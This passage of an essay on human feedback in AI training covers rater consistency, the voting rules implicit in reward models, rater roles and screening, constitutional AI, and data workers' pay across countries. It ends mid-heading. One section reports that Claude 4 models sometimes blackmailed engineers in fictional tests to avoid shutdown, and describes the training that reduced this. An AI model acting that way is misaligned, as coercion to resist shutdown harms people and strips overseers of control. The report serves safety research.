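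To test whether this affects training data, the researchers simulated a common set-up with the PluriHarms scores. They drew five raters for each prompt and labelled it harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. But in their appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts flipped when they used only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The first count is 11.3% of prompts, and the two together make 18.7%. They do not reconcile these figures, so the effect of removing inconsistent raters may be closer to one prompt in nine than one in five.

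Removing the less consistent half of the raters also made the pool stricter, because the more consistent half scored prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Race, gender, age, education and income barely predicted who was inconsistent, at least among the 97 raters in that analysis. A developer could therefore apply this filter, keep roughly the same racial make-up among raters and still get a noticeably stricter model.

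The measure behind these results compares how much a person's scores vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. A rater who carefully separates mild requests about privacy from serious ones can therefore wrongly look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on this measure would produce better reward models.

They recommend cheap checks during data collection, such as repeating 5% of the items, which would add about $250 to the $5,000 budget of a task with 10,000 ratings. They also suggest letting raters answer "unsure" and paying them in a way that does not penalise careful work. Unlike filtering, which only removes the raters who produced bad data, changing how raters are paid would change the working conditions that led to it.

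### Why one score can hide a minority's view

A single score can hide what a minority thinks, even if every response is a genuine preference, because indifferent raters and divided raters can produce the same score. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each rater makes only one comparison, no analysis of the choices alone can distinguish indifference from an even split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons from each rater are enough in theory, under certain assumptions about how people choose, if the developer records which rater made each comparison.

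The score also loses information about how much people care. Suppose 90% of raters find joke X slightly funnier than Y, putting it 0.5 points ahead on their own private scales. The other 10% find X deeply insulting and put it 6 points behind. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, the majority will choose X 62% of the time and the minority almost never. X wins 56% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, even though Y is ahead by 0.15 points on average across everyone's private scales. However strongly a rater objects to X, they can reject it only once per comparison. Averaging the private scales assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, which many economists doubt, but anyone who thinks a deep insult outweighs a slight preference is making a comparison of this kind.

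Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a model trained on pooled comparisons affects people's welfare, on average, as if it picked a random rater for each question and did what that rater would choose. A rater's chance of being picked is their share of the comparisons on that question, so recruitment and the number of comparisons each rater makes determine whose preferences the model follows.

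The proof assumes that users ask the same mix of questions that raters saw, and that the model gives each answer about as often as the scores predict raters would choose it. Pushing the model harder towards high scores moves it further from this lottery and closer to always giving the highest-scoring answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that picking raters at random can do very badly when a small group cares intensely and a large majority leans weakly the other way, as with the joke. They did not find that pattern in the four datasets they studied, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

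### What social choice theory says about averaging

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, can identify the voting rule that a reward model already applies. With unlimited comparisons and a freely adjustable score for every answer, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to another answer picked at random.

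Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank X first, Y second and Z third, where Z is a slightly worse rewording of Y. The other 40 rank Y first, Z second and X third. X beats each rival 60% of the time. Y beats X 40% of the time and Z 100% of the time, an average of 70%, so Y wins under Borda count, which ranks options by their average win rate. No rater ranks Y last, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes Borda count as "favoring consensus candidates".

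Averaging can thus protect a minority from an answer it strongly dislikes. But if the developer had left out Z, X would have beaten Y by 60 to 40, so the winner depends on how many rewordings of each answer the developer happened to generate, as well as on what the raters think.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This produces a different rule, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. It ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, and in this example it picks X. Majority votes also exaggerate leads. If 65% of raters prefer an answer, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will prefer it 76% of the time. Coyne suggests that a yes-or-no label can suit a factual question, where disagreement is probably error, but that a percentage is better for community standards, where the developer wants to know how opinion is divided.

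Neither rule can rank answers faithfully when majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that any single winner then misrepresents a divided group. Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. It trains the model to produce a mix of answers such that raters would not, on average, prefer any other mix.

Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, so they cannot adjust each score independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), a suitable reweighting of the loss can prevent this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO, which drops the separate reward model, still leaves open whose preferences should count.

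*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) appeals to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not apply directly to RLHF, which works with probabilities and continuous scores. The weaker conclusion that every averaging rule favours some people over others still holds. A developer can use mathematics to identify the trade-offs each rule makes, but not to decide which trade-offs are acceptable.

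### Alternatives and what they cost

One alternative is to protect the people whom the model serves worst. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several rules using the preferences of 2,387 raters from a five-country dataset. Some raters were worse off under both ordinary RLHF and the model that maximised average welfare than if the model had chosen between answers at random. A welfare floor prevents this by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it, and the strictest version makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

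Average welfare fell as the researchers raised the floor, mostly because accommodating a few raters' preferences left everyone else worse off. A floor also protects unusual preferences of every kind, including a taste for cruel answers, so someone has to decide which preferences deserve protection.

A developer can instead protect groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method that gives different mixes of answers to different, possibly overlapping groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, the best single mix of coffees would have given the worst-served group 1.28 times the satisfaction it got. Their method cut this ratio to 1.08.

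To use the method, a developer has to know which groups each person belongs to, both in training and whenever that person uses the model. If the groups were racial, the developer would need to record or guess each user's race. The developer would also have to sample fifty times as many people to get results as precise for a group that makes up 1% of the population as for one that makes up 50%.

Modelling each rater separately avoids sorting people into groups, but it takes a lot of data. With about 57 comparisons per person, Wojtowicz and colleagues correctly predicted 74.5% of held-out choices between chatbot answers. With about 480 per person, they reached 87.8% on kidney allocation, though that task was probably easier because it had only five features to weigh. They also estimated how including each rater affected every other rater, but estimates from two random halves of the chatbot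 data had a correlation of only 0.39.

In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, or 6.9% when they allowed for combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from differences between the prompts, which limits how high these figures could be. Even so, a developer could tell little from a rater's race, age and politics alone about how that person would score a given prompt. Models adapted to individual raters predicted those raters' scores better than models of the consensus did.

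Personalised rewards fit the chatbot to each user. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of a pool prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. A single averaged model will tend towards directness, while a personalised one can satisfy both groups. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation. The risks include filter bubbles, manipulation and locking people into the values they already have, so Gârbacea proposes keeping some safety limits the same for everyone.

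Personalisation works best when an answer affects only the person who reads it. If one user enjoys jokes that demean another group, fitting a model to that user does not take the group's objections into account unless the shared limits cover such jokes. Personalisation also shifts influence from raters to users. A Kenyan rater who never uses the finished chatbot has no personal version to shape, so their comparisons affect only the parts of the model that everyone shares.

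## Whose standards raters are asked to apply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a popular song that contains a racial slur. One answer prints the slur and another replaces it with asterisks. A rater comparing them could go by what the developer would want, whether the slur is likely to hurt someone, what most people would find offensive, or their own view of what chatbots should do. These standards can favour different answers, and the rater's click does not show which standard they used.

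### Whom to recruit and how to check them

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Raters who follow the developer's wishes extend the developer's judgement, those who judge whether an output is likely to hurt people or what the public thinks provide evidence, and those who decide what chatbots should do exercise authority. Coyne works out how a developer should recruit and check raters for each role, and when it is a fault for the pool not to resemble the public.

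| What raters do | Whom to recruit | How to check their answers | Is an unrepresentative pool a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | People likely to judge as the developer would | Against the developer's own labels or one another's | No |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge, including first-hand experience | Against one another's | Only if it lacks knowledge that some groups have |
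| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither check is suitable | Usually |
| Exercise authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Neither check is suitable | Yes |

A developer that wants raters to copy its judgement does not need a cross-section of the public. Coyne calls complaints about representation misplaced in this case, and would expect such raters to resemble the developer's own staff. But a developer can also train people who are unlike its staff, as OpenAI did with raters in Southeast Asia. The complaint then applies to the developer rather than the raters. If its staff have a narrow idea of what is offensive, raters who copy their judgement perfectly will apply the same narrow idea.

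Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem explains why more raters usually mean stronger evidence on questions of fact. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether an answer is harmful, and they make their mistakes independently. A majority of five will be right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each rater has only a 40% chance, a majority of five will be right 32% of the time, and adding raters makes the majority less accurate. People who have never come across a particular slur may be in this position. Coyne points out that the people a decision affects can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. A group that is 1% of the population may therefore need to make up far more than 1% of the raters on a question about insults to that group.

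Finding out what a community thinks is more like running a poll. If the pool of raters leaves out part of the community, the estimate will be inaccurate. Coyne argues that this also wrongs the people left out, much as their absence from politics or art would.

Raters with authority need no expertise, and nobody has elected them, so their claim to decide depends on how the developer selected them. One objection is that they can't have authority over a company that designs their task and pays them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies with power to supervise those governments. The comparison shows that such an arrangement is possible, but a law usually protects an agency's independence, while a developer can stop sending a rater work.

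Some of the roles raters play conflict with each other. For example, a developer that selects raters because they agree with it removes the independence that authority requires. Raters' judgements can more easily serve as both evidence and authority, much as people may respect a jury's verdict both because juries tend to be right and because of how courts choose them.

### How OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT

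OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork to write and compare answers for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI chose them. Candidates flagged sensitive content, ranked answers to customers' prompts and wrote answers to some delicate prompts. The researchers measured how often each candidate's flags and rankings matched their own, with a soft cutoff of 75%, and marked the written answers out of 7, with a soft cutoff of 6.

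The researchers also wanted a team that could recognise sensitive speech about many groups. They could not legally hire people by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging, then made the final choice subjectively.

The researchers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater comparing a refusal with a useful answer to a dangerous request could therefore correctly choose the useful answer in training and the refusal in evaluation, without changing their own opinion.

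OpenAI had considerable but incomplete control over the standard its raters applied. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension mainly because the researchers said they were aligning it to their own preferences, but that remark comes second in a list of four influences. The first is the raters' own preferences, and the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The list also includes OpenAI's customers, who wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model. The waiting list for access had started with OpenAI employees, which tilted the customer base towards the company's own networks. Most comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so a rater's disagreement with the researchers could go straight into the training data.

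Coyne sees a minor inconsistency in testing candidates for agreement while also asking which groups they understood. One possible defence, which Coyne's own scheme allows, is that the researchers may have preferred raters to notice insults that the researchers themselves would miss. But the agreement test works against that aim. A candidate who matched the researchers on 14 of 20 items, and correctly flagged insults they had overlooked on the other six, would score 70% and fall below the cutoff.

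The screening test was not necessary for consistent answers. OpenAI hired a separate group of raters from the same vendors without screening them, and they agreed with one another 77% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also suggested, as a possible improvement to their method, that when a text affects a minority group, the judgements of raters from that group should perhaps count for more.

### Anthropic's unfiltered pool

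A month later, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which took a different approach. People chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In a separate task, people tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers gave raters little guidance on what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, beyond telling them that lying is not helpful.

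Most of these raters came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. About 20 of them had produced around 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed the work of this group and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. Every comparison had equal weight, so if the 80% share held throughout the project, these 20 or so people each had about 4% of the influence on average.

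The researchers banned a few people for very poor work but did not remove anyone for disagreeing with them. A later check showed that raters agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time, when random clicking would have given 50%. The average rater might well have failed OpenAI's test, though the tasks were different. Even so, a reward model trained on the raters' choices picked the better answer 86% of the time on a separate test written by Anthropic. Individual mistakes may partly cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, or the separate test may have been easier.

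Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", which supports Coyne's reading of the raters' judgements as evidence. Coyne also suggests that the researchers weakened this evidence by discussing hard cases with raters on Slack. Bai and colleagues give other purposes for the channel, such as checking that pay was fair and letting raters report problems.

A better reason to doubt how much standing these raters had is that the researchers wanted to find out whether their training method worked. For that purpose it hardly mattered what raters meant by "harmful", so the researchers could easily defer to them. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had avoided the question of how deployed AI systems should behave, and wrote that it "should not be the provenance of researchers only". They suggested that an independent organisation might collect the comparisons and give a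 wider range of people a say in how it did so, which could have given raters something closer to authority.

The researchers were stricter about who could take part. They tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce, but found the quality "considerably lower" and settled on experienced workers in the United States. They based this on spot-checks and say they did not study it systematically. Because they judged quality largely by people's writing, they may have mistaken fluent English for good judgement. Nationality and language explain the decision more simply than race does. Still, the researchers relied on an informal impression to exclude most of the world's crowdworkers from the group that produced most of the data.

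### When a developer keeps control but credits the public

Both research teams were open about their methods. Coyne's concern is misattribution, in which developers describe their raters as independent experts or as representatives of the public while keeping control of the raters' judgements.

A developer could recruit 1,000 people who match a country's population by age, sex and race, and still write their instructions, remove those who disagree too often with its own staff, and discard any result it dislikes. If the chatbot later gave offensive answers, the developer could blame the public's preferences. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting a term that the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham use for similar conduct. Coyne presents it as a risk and accuses no particular company of it.

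The demographic figures in this example could all be accurate. To detect the problem, an outsider would need to see the instructions, the reasons raters were removed, and a record of what the developer did when it disagreed with the raters.

Instructions can also leave raters unsure of their role. OpenAI told its raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and gave definitions and examples, such as not assuming that "football" means American football. Coyne argues that raters could still wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. If raters choose differently, the reward model learns from a mixture of standards. Coyne thinks this uncertainty may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

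### Guessing what the client wants

Raters whose pay depends on the client's approval have a reason to settle doubtful cases in the client's favour. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) call this "performative alignment" in *The Consensus Trap*. They write that the threat of non-payment makes workers in the Global South suppress their own cultural views and guess "what the requester wants".

If they are right, raters may not report their own standards even when a developer asks for them. For example, a developer might hire people in Nairobi to say what Kenyans find offensive, and they might answer with their best guess about what Americans find offensive. The reward model would then learn little about Kenyan opinion, even though the pool of raters looked Kenyan.

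Munir and colleagues reached this conclusion by reviewing research on data annotation, which includes rating chatbots but also tasks such as labelling images. They started with 30,897 papers from seven academic conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search narrowed these to 3,043, and they kept 489 after reading titles and abstracts. They then read those in full, kept 346 and grouped them by theme.

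The claim about guessing cites only three of these papers, all from 2022. One is about low-income women doing crowd work. The fieldwork for all three must have taken place before ChatGPT made preference comparisons a large business. Of the 346 papers, 29 were mainly about AI alignment or RLHF, and 35 focused on the Global South.

A review like this can show that researchers have described a problem in more than one setting, suggest how the problem arises, and reveal gaps, such as the scarcity of research on the countries where many raters live. It cannot show what proportion of raters guess, because the 346 papers are not a random sample of workplaces, and researchers tend to study places where they expect to find problems. The keywords included "invisible work" and "epistemic justice", which favour papers critical of the industry. The review also leaves out journals, and its authors acknowledge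 that it under-represents regional conferences and practitioners' own accounts.

A platform could measure the effect more directly by randomly guaranteeing some raters their pay whatever they choose, leaving others at risk of having their work rejected, and giving both groups the same comparisons. If the groups chose differently, the threat of non-payment would be the likely cause. Repeating the experiment in several countries would show whether it affects raters in poorer countries more, as one would expect if they have fewer other sources of income.

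### Written constitutions and AI feedback

With AI feedback, no human rater has to guess what the client wants. In constitutional AI, the best-known version, the developer writes the principles that the language model applies. Coyne regards writing the principles as a form of extension, because they are specific enough to convey the developer's preferences. The model's judgements are a kind of evidence. When it classifies an answer as demeaning or not, it draws on how people used that word in the text it learned from. Those people have some influence on the result, but they never agreed to the task and cannot object to how the model interprets their words.

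Some versions of Constitutional AI give other people a larger part. Collective Constitutional AI lets members of the public choose the principles. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a language model to infer principles from raters' comparisons, so people who only chose between answers help to shape written rules.

Anthropic's recent work shows how much a written standard can now do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure in the company's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it was ordinary RLHF on chat conversations, which included no examples of a model using software tools to act on its own.

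Researchers tried several ways to reduce misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4. In one, they trained it on thousands of examples, selected by a language model, of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's own RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think that the reward model, too, poorly captured how an AI should behave in such situations.

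A small set of conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas worked much better. The researchers divided Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) into sections. They had Claude write a user's question based on a section, improve the question, draft an answer, and then rewrite the answer to fit the section as closely as possible. Training on these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%, compared with 19% without the final rewriting step.

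No rater takes part in any of these steps. The people who write the constitution set the standard, and Claude applies it. Anthropic has since used these methods, together with documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, to change its safety training. Kutasov and colleagues do not report what share of the comparisons still comes from people. Human feedback had not disappeared by early 2026, given the size of Anthropic's feedback platforms.

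Anthropic has had AI agents look for ways to fix ten alignment failures, and it sees early signs that automating this kind of training "could become practical in the near term". It did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

As written principles replace raters' comparisons, thousands of raters lose influence to the few people who write the principles. A demographic survey of raters would not include those writers. Racial inequality among raters would then affect the model's behaviour less, though it would still matter just as much to the raters themselves.

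### Most of the comparisons and no standing

Suppose raters in Kenya supply 700,000 of a million comparisons, and the developer has trained them to apply its policy. They have 70% of the influence on the reward model, but if the developer replaced them with equally well-trained raters in Canada, the model would be much the same. If all the Kenyan raters thought the policy was wrong, the developer would treat their objections as errors and correct them.

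A group can therefore supply most of the comparisons and have no say in the standard that raters apply. Its members' work determines how accurately the reward model follows that standard. A developer that cites the number of African or Asian raters in its pool has shown where the work took place, but not that anyone took those raters' views into account.

This does not by itself support the theory of racial capitalism, because a highly paid American doctor can lack standing in the same way. The weak version of the theory holds for standing only if developers treat raters of different races differently on comparable tasks, for example by accepting white raters' views of what is offensive as evidence while making Black raters follow a rulebook. Neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic study compares raters in this way.

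### The developers' case for keeping control

The best argument for developer control is accountability. If a chatbot tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, somebody has to answer for it. A company that chose the standard cannot easily blame its raters. If it had agreed to be bound by a panel, it could claim good reason not to interfere, and perhaps nobody would be responsible. Coyne takes this danger seriously and accepts that keeping responsibility with the developer may be better.

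Companies also have an interest in how their products speak, because their reputations depend on it. Coyne thinks this justifies letting companies decide matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral.

Developers also have good reason to overrule some of their raters' mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that their raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Ouyang and colleagues note that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, so someone has to choose between them. They also kept their team of raters small to stay in close contact with it, which would be harder with a large cross-section of the public.

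The democratic objection to these arguments is that they leave a few people at private companies to settle questions that affect everyone. Coyne thinks this risks elitism and paternalism, particularly on political questions such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The result is a fact, but refusing to state it is a political choice, and Coyne would give the public authority over that choice. Developers should rely on evidence from people who know the facts about medicine doses, and find out what the community thinks about offensive words in songs.

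Coyne therefore recommends separate feedback processes for different kinds of question. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide which process a question belongs to and what happens when the results conflict. A developer that makes those decisions alone keeps much of the control it appears to give away. Coyne suggests that the three roles apply to these decisions too, but does not say which role should settle such conflicts.

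Accountability is a good reason to give the developer the final say, but it doesn't justify disregarding raters' objections. A company could consider those objections, record when it overrules them and explain why, and still be fully responsible for the outcome. The argument from accountability also requires that outsiders can see what standard the company chose, and in the 2025 transparency index neither OpenAI nor Anthropic received any credit for disclosing its instructions.

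## What raters are paid, and what the pay gaps show

Companies pay from about $1 to more than $150 an hour for the human work that trains AI. The range is wide partly because it covers different jobs. A moderator who removes violent videos from Facebook, a worker who draws boxes around cars in photographs and a lawyer who compares two answers about a contract may all appear in one survey as "data workers", but only the lawyer makes preference comparisons. Few surveys cover raters alone, so most published figures are only a rough guide to raters' pay.

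### The Kenyan work for OpenAI

One of the best-known pay figures is for a different job, labelling text. In 2023, TIME reported that Kenyan workers who did this for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. The figure is reliable because TIME saw payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the workers. Their employer was Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company that markets itself as an "ethical AI" firm.

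The workers reviewed tens of thousands of passages, including hate speech and detailed descriptions of murder and child abuse. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, their work was meant to train ChatGPT to detect and filter out such language. Labels on single passages are not preference comparisons, and there is no public evidence that any of Sama's labels went into a reward model. OpenAI hired its raters for InstructGPT through other companies. It may have reused Sama's labels in ways it has not disclosed, but the present evidence does not support citing the $2 figure as a rater's wage.

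At least one early feedback pool differed sharply from Sama's workforce. The raters who made Anthropic's 2022 comparisons all lived in the United States, and 68% of them were white, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025).

### Surveys in Kenya

More recent figures come from WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). WageIndicator, which collects wage data worldwide, ran a survey with Kenya's Data Labelers Association while Meta was ending its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 people were losing their jobs. The 57 respondents averaged about 27 years old, and most had a bachelor's degree.

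In the month before the survey, men earned an average of 26,107 Kenyan shillings, about $200, from their main platform or employer. Women earned 21,850 shillings, or 16% less. WageIndicator did not adjust these averages for hours, and some men reported up to 229 paid hours in a month, so longer hours may explain part of the gap. Women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although the law does not guarantee it to them. Only two in ten men and none of the women earned WageIndicator's Living Tariff, which adds a self-employed worker's own costs, such as insurance, power and internet access, to the cost of living.

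These 57 people volunteered, many presumably through an association that campaigns for better pay, at a time when layoffs were worrying people across the industry. Their answers can show that such conditions exist but not how common they are.

Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, found 17 companies doing moderation and labelling work in 43 African countries, mostly for North American and European clients. They also analysed questionnaire responses from 81 workers, nearly all in Kenya. Seventy-eight were content moderators and only three worked purely as labellers, so the results provide little evidence about raters. The African Content Moderators Union sent out the questionnaire, five of its members helped write the paper, and 67 of the respondents were out of work at the time.

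Of the 58 people who answered the salary question, 34 had earned between $251 and $500 a month. Kenya's average is $590. The paper reports that 42 people (72%) earned $500 or less, but this seems to leave out five who earned less than $100. Including them brings the total to 47 (81%).

Working conditions were also poor. Fifteen of the 63 people had contracts shorter than three months, 14 of them at Sama, and another seven had no contract. Of the 62 who reported their actual hours, 38 worked more than eight hours a day. Fear of reprisal for speaking up was a problem for 52 of the 63.

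### Latin America, Europe and the United States

The Latin American evidence is thinner. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) reports a survey of 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela, most of them women. Half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently, and 71.4% had two or more jobs. That percentage is impossible with 30 answers, so some respondents must have skipped the question. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a labelling company, and recruited respondents through existing networks of annotators. Unpaid work is still plausible. A Venezuelan labeller in Colombia told the news agency AFP that one employer had failed to pay about $900 for three months' work.

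American workers earn much more per hour, though many still struggle. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union, the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 people and 15 interviews. Their jobs included rating search results and moderating content as well as evaluating chatbots. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% earned anything while they waited. The organisers recruited people through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted those with complaints.

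AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* covers work closer to that of raters. Reporters spoke at length to more than 50 people who worked for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, and for its competitors. Nearly all of them trained language models by writing prompts or judging answers. One man in Britain earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of tasks but nothing for another 12 hours of training, so he actually earned $11.25 an hour. Counting unpaid time, other workers estimated that they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany.

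AlgorithmWatch interviewed an Indian worker who was certainly a rater, because the job was to compare two models' answers to the same prompt, the task on which reward models depend. The worker spent about five hours a day on this for three days and would have earned roughly $20 to $30, or $1.33 to $2 an hour, but the platform suspended the worker's account for an alleged policy breach and paid nothing. One person's experience can't establish a typical wage.

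### What experts earn, and Anthropic's minimum

Experts are recruited in a separate market with higher pay. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers who supply coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to AI developers at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Even these experts have little security. Outlier's advertisements offer machine-learning specialists up to $150 an hour, while *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, a recruitment page for people fluent in English, offers up to $15. Recruiters have a reason to advertise the highest rate, so typical earnings may be lower.

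Experts don't always get specialist work. A scientist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a company looked for biology experts but gave them nearly all the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

Developers can raise pay by setting conditions for their suppliers. In Rojas's October 2025 AFP investigation, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Anthropic said it requires suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. OpenAI said it had strict rules on fair pay but gave no figure. Scale AI said it matches or exceeds the minimum wage wherever it operates, but the campaign group SOMO cites a 2025 report in which Filipino workers for Scale said they earned less than the legal minimum.

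At Anthropic's rate of $16 an hour, Kenyan men in WageIndicator's survey would earn their average monthly pay in twelve and a half hours. Forty paid hours a week would earn them about $2,770 a month, nearly five times the Kenyan average. Rojas does not report whether the minimum applies in every country or how Anthropic checks it. If it covers only time spent on tasks, unpaid waiting and training could considerably lower workers' actual hourly pay. A single worldwide minimum might also lead suppliers to hire fewer people in Kenya, since they hire there largely because labour is cheap. In the United States, $16 is barely above the median in the survey of data workers.

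### What workers' organisations want

Kenya's Data Labelers Association grew from about 800 members in October 2025 to 1,100 by June 2026. Rojas reports that it wants a code of conduct for labelling platforms that covers employment contracts, fair pay, the right to organise, breaks and psychological support for people who see harmful material. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the association also wants to end the harshest non-disclosure agreements. Such agreements can stop workers from naming a company that owes them money, as happened to the Venezuelan labeller whose employer failed to pay her.

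At an event the association held in Nairobi in early 2026, one speaker compared technology companies to the British company that once ruled the region. "We are just products, part of their operation," she told the workers. Her comparison resembles Bhambra and Holmwood's argument that colonialism explains more than racial capitalism does.

The African Content Moderators Union wants employers to treat its members as skilled professionals. Pidoux and colleagues interpret this through the philosopher Axel Honneth's idea of a "struggle for recognition", in which people need others to esteem their work in order to see their own value. They stress that the moderators object only to the terms of the work, not to the work itself. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a separate project, data workers in countries including Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Germany study their own workplaces and publish the results.

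Organising carries risks in rich countries too. GlobalLogic, a contractor that helps train Google's Gemini models, dismissed almost 250 people in the United States in September 2025 after several had complained about pay and conditions. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, had joined the Alphabet Workers Union to campaign for sick leave, paid holidays and affordable health care. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said GlobalLogic was responsible for its workers' conditions. The timing does not prove retaliation, but Google's answer illustrates why workers struggle to hold anyone to account when the developer controls the budget and says the contractor is the employer.

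### The same task in different countries

Comparing Kenyan labellers with American lawyers can't separate the effect of country from the effect of the job. A fair test would compare people doing the same work in different countries, and Outlier comes close to saying that it would pay them differently. In its guide for prospective workers, the company gives a range of $10 to $50 an hour and lists location among the factors that affect pay, along with expertise and project needs. It also says that it attaches rates to individual tasks, not to workers' accounts, so it is unclear how much difference location makes.

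Research projects tend to state their rates more explicitly. For *GENDIS* (2026), a study of how people discuss gender in YouTube comments, three annotators in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled comments from their own country. They each spent about 10 to 12 hours, and the researchers paid them at their institution's consultancy rates, which vary by country and by the consultant's level. This is direct evidence of pay that depends on location, though the annotators were not training a chatbot.

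Another project shows that researchers can choose to pay a single rate. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) paid people in India and Nigeria $19.50 an hour, well above the median wage in both countries, to judge the same sets of three stories. A small research project can afford this more easily than a company that needs millions of comparisons, but the organisers evidently had no practical difficulty paying one rate in two countries.

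According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, platforms like Outlier pay what is customary in each country, which has led to a black market in accounts. People in poorer countries buy or rent accounts registered in richer ones, hide their location, and do the tasks as if they lived in Canada or Italy. Reporters posing as a Romanian account owner offered workers 40% of the earnings and heard from six people in Kenya, one of whom said the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%.

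This resembles an experiment in which a researcher submits identical work from accounts in different countries. If a Kenyan can do a Canadian's tasks well enough to keep the account open, ability does not explain why a Kenyan account would earn less. However, some Kenyans may have rented foreign accounts because they had no other way to get work, since Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, had closed in Kenya in March 2024. The Indian case is clearer, because few people wanted Indian accounts when the pay was so low. A man in India offered the reporters an Outlier account there for just $25.

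Much of this evidence comes from people trying to sell something or get hired, and one seller took the reporters' $100 without handing over an account. Outlier said it verifies identities and deactivates suspicious accounts, but did not answer the reporters' specific questions. Even so, AlgorithmWatch's findings, Outlier's own statement and the large gap Privacy International reported between Kenyan and American pay for one type of work all indicate that location affects what people earn for similar tasks. Nobody has published a controlled comparison for raters.

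### Does lower pay mean lower worth?

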